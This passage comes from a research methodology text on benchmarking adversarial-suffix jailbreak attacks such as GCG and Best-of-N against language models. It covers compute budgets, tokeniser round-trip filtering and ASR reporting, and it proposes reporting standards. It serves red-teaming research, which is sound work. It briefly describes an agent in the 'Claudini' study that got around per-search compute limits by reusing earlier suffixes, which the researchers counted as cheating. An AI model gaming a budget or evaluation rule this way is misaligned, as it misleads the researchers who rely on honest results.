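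The size of the budget also affects the ranking. When Ben-Tov and Sharif cut the budget to $10^{16}$ FLOPs, the new ranking correlated only moderately with the original (0.58). Methods that build a suffix one token at a time moved up because they reach a low loss quickly and then stop improving. Running time is a less reliable measure than FLOPs because it depends on the software. Two implementations of GCG reached similar losses after 500 steps, but one took about 60 minutes and the other 149.

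*AdversariaLLM* records compute, time and the number of queries, and separates the resources used to find an attack from those used to sample replies. This matters for methods such as Best-of-N, which repeatedly makes small random changes to a prompt until one works. Best-of-N uses few resources to find a prompt and many to sample replies, while GCG does the reverse.

A trained attack model adds a cost that comes before any attack. If training costs $C_{\text{train}}$ and each attack then costs $C_{\text{use}}$, the cost per case over $m$ cases is

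$$\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{m} + C_{\text{use}}$$

Such a model may use far more compute than GCG for one request and far less for a thousand, so any comparison has to state how many requests share the training compute.

Compute budgets can also have loopholes. In one run of *Claudini*, the agent ran out of real improvements and began starting each search from the best suffix of the previous one. Each search stayed within its limit, but the final suffix also depended on the compute used in all the earlier searches. The researchers treated this as cheating and left those variants out of the results.

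### What filtering costs

A round-trip filter can look like a disadvantage or an advantage, depending on how the researcher sets the budget. If GCG draws 512 candidates per step and 56.4% fail the whole-conversation check, as in the data from *AdversariaLLM*, about 223 remain.

Without a filter, a step takes the equivalent of 515 model runs, 512 to score the candidates and three for the gradient. An attacker who types can use only 223 of those candidates, so each usable candidate requires 2.3 runs. If the software filters before scoring, the step takes 226 runs, or about one per usable candidate.

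In 500 steps, the unfiltered search scores 256,000 candidates and the filtered search about 112,000, which makes the filter look like a disadvantage. If both searches get the same amount of compute instead, the filtered search can run about 1,140 steps in place of 500. It then scores nearly as many candidates as the unfiltered search, and text can produce all of them. Software that filters candidates only after scoring them does not gain these extra steps.

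FLOP counts don't include the time the tokeniser takes to decode and re-encode 512 conversations at every step. A researcher comparing running times should include it.

### What to report

Other researchers could compare results across different kinds of input if each study reported the following:

1. How each attack reached the model, both during the search and in the final test: as vectors, token IDs, a raw string, chat messages or text planted in a document.
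2. Which filter the search used, whether it checked the suffix or the whole conversation, whether it ran before or after scoring, and what happened when every candidate failed.
3. The share of all finished attacks, including failed ones, whose full input survives a round trip with the target's tokeniser, template and settings.
4. The token-level and text-level ASR of the same finished attacks, with the same judge, reply length and number of attempts. An attack written as text needs only the second.
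5. Where to find the exact strings and the complete token IDs.
6. Whether the baselines followed the same rules for input, filtering, length and compute, and how much tuning they received.

The result files from *AdversariaLLM* already cover much of this. Besides the token IDs from every step, they can hold the conversation as text, the replies, the judges' scores, the loss and the compute used. Researchers who don't want to publish working attacks can share these files privately and publish only the totals.

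A comparison should also specify which version of a paper it cites. An abstract of *Claudini* on the ICML conference website reports a best ASR of 40% on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, compared with at most 10% for existing methods. The full paper reports 80% and 48%.

For attack A in the invented example, the entry could be short: "Unfiltered search over token IDs; 40 of 100 full inputs survive the round trip; ASR 90% as token IDs and 60% as text; strings and IDs saved; attack B tested on the same requests with the same compute, but with a suffix-only filter." From the last clause, readers would know that the two searches followed different rules, so the difference between their ASRs may come partly from the filter.
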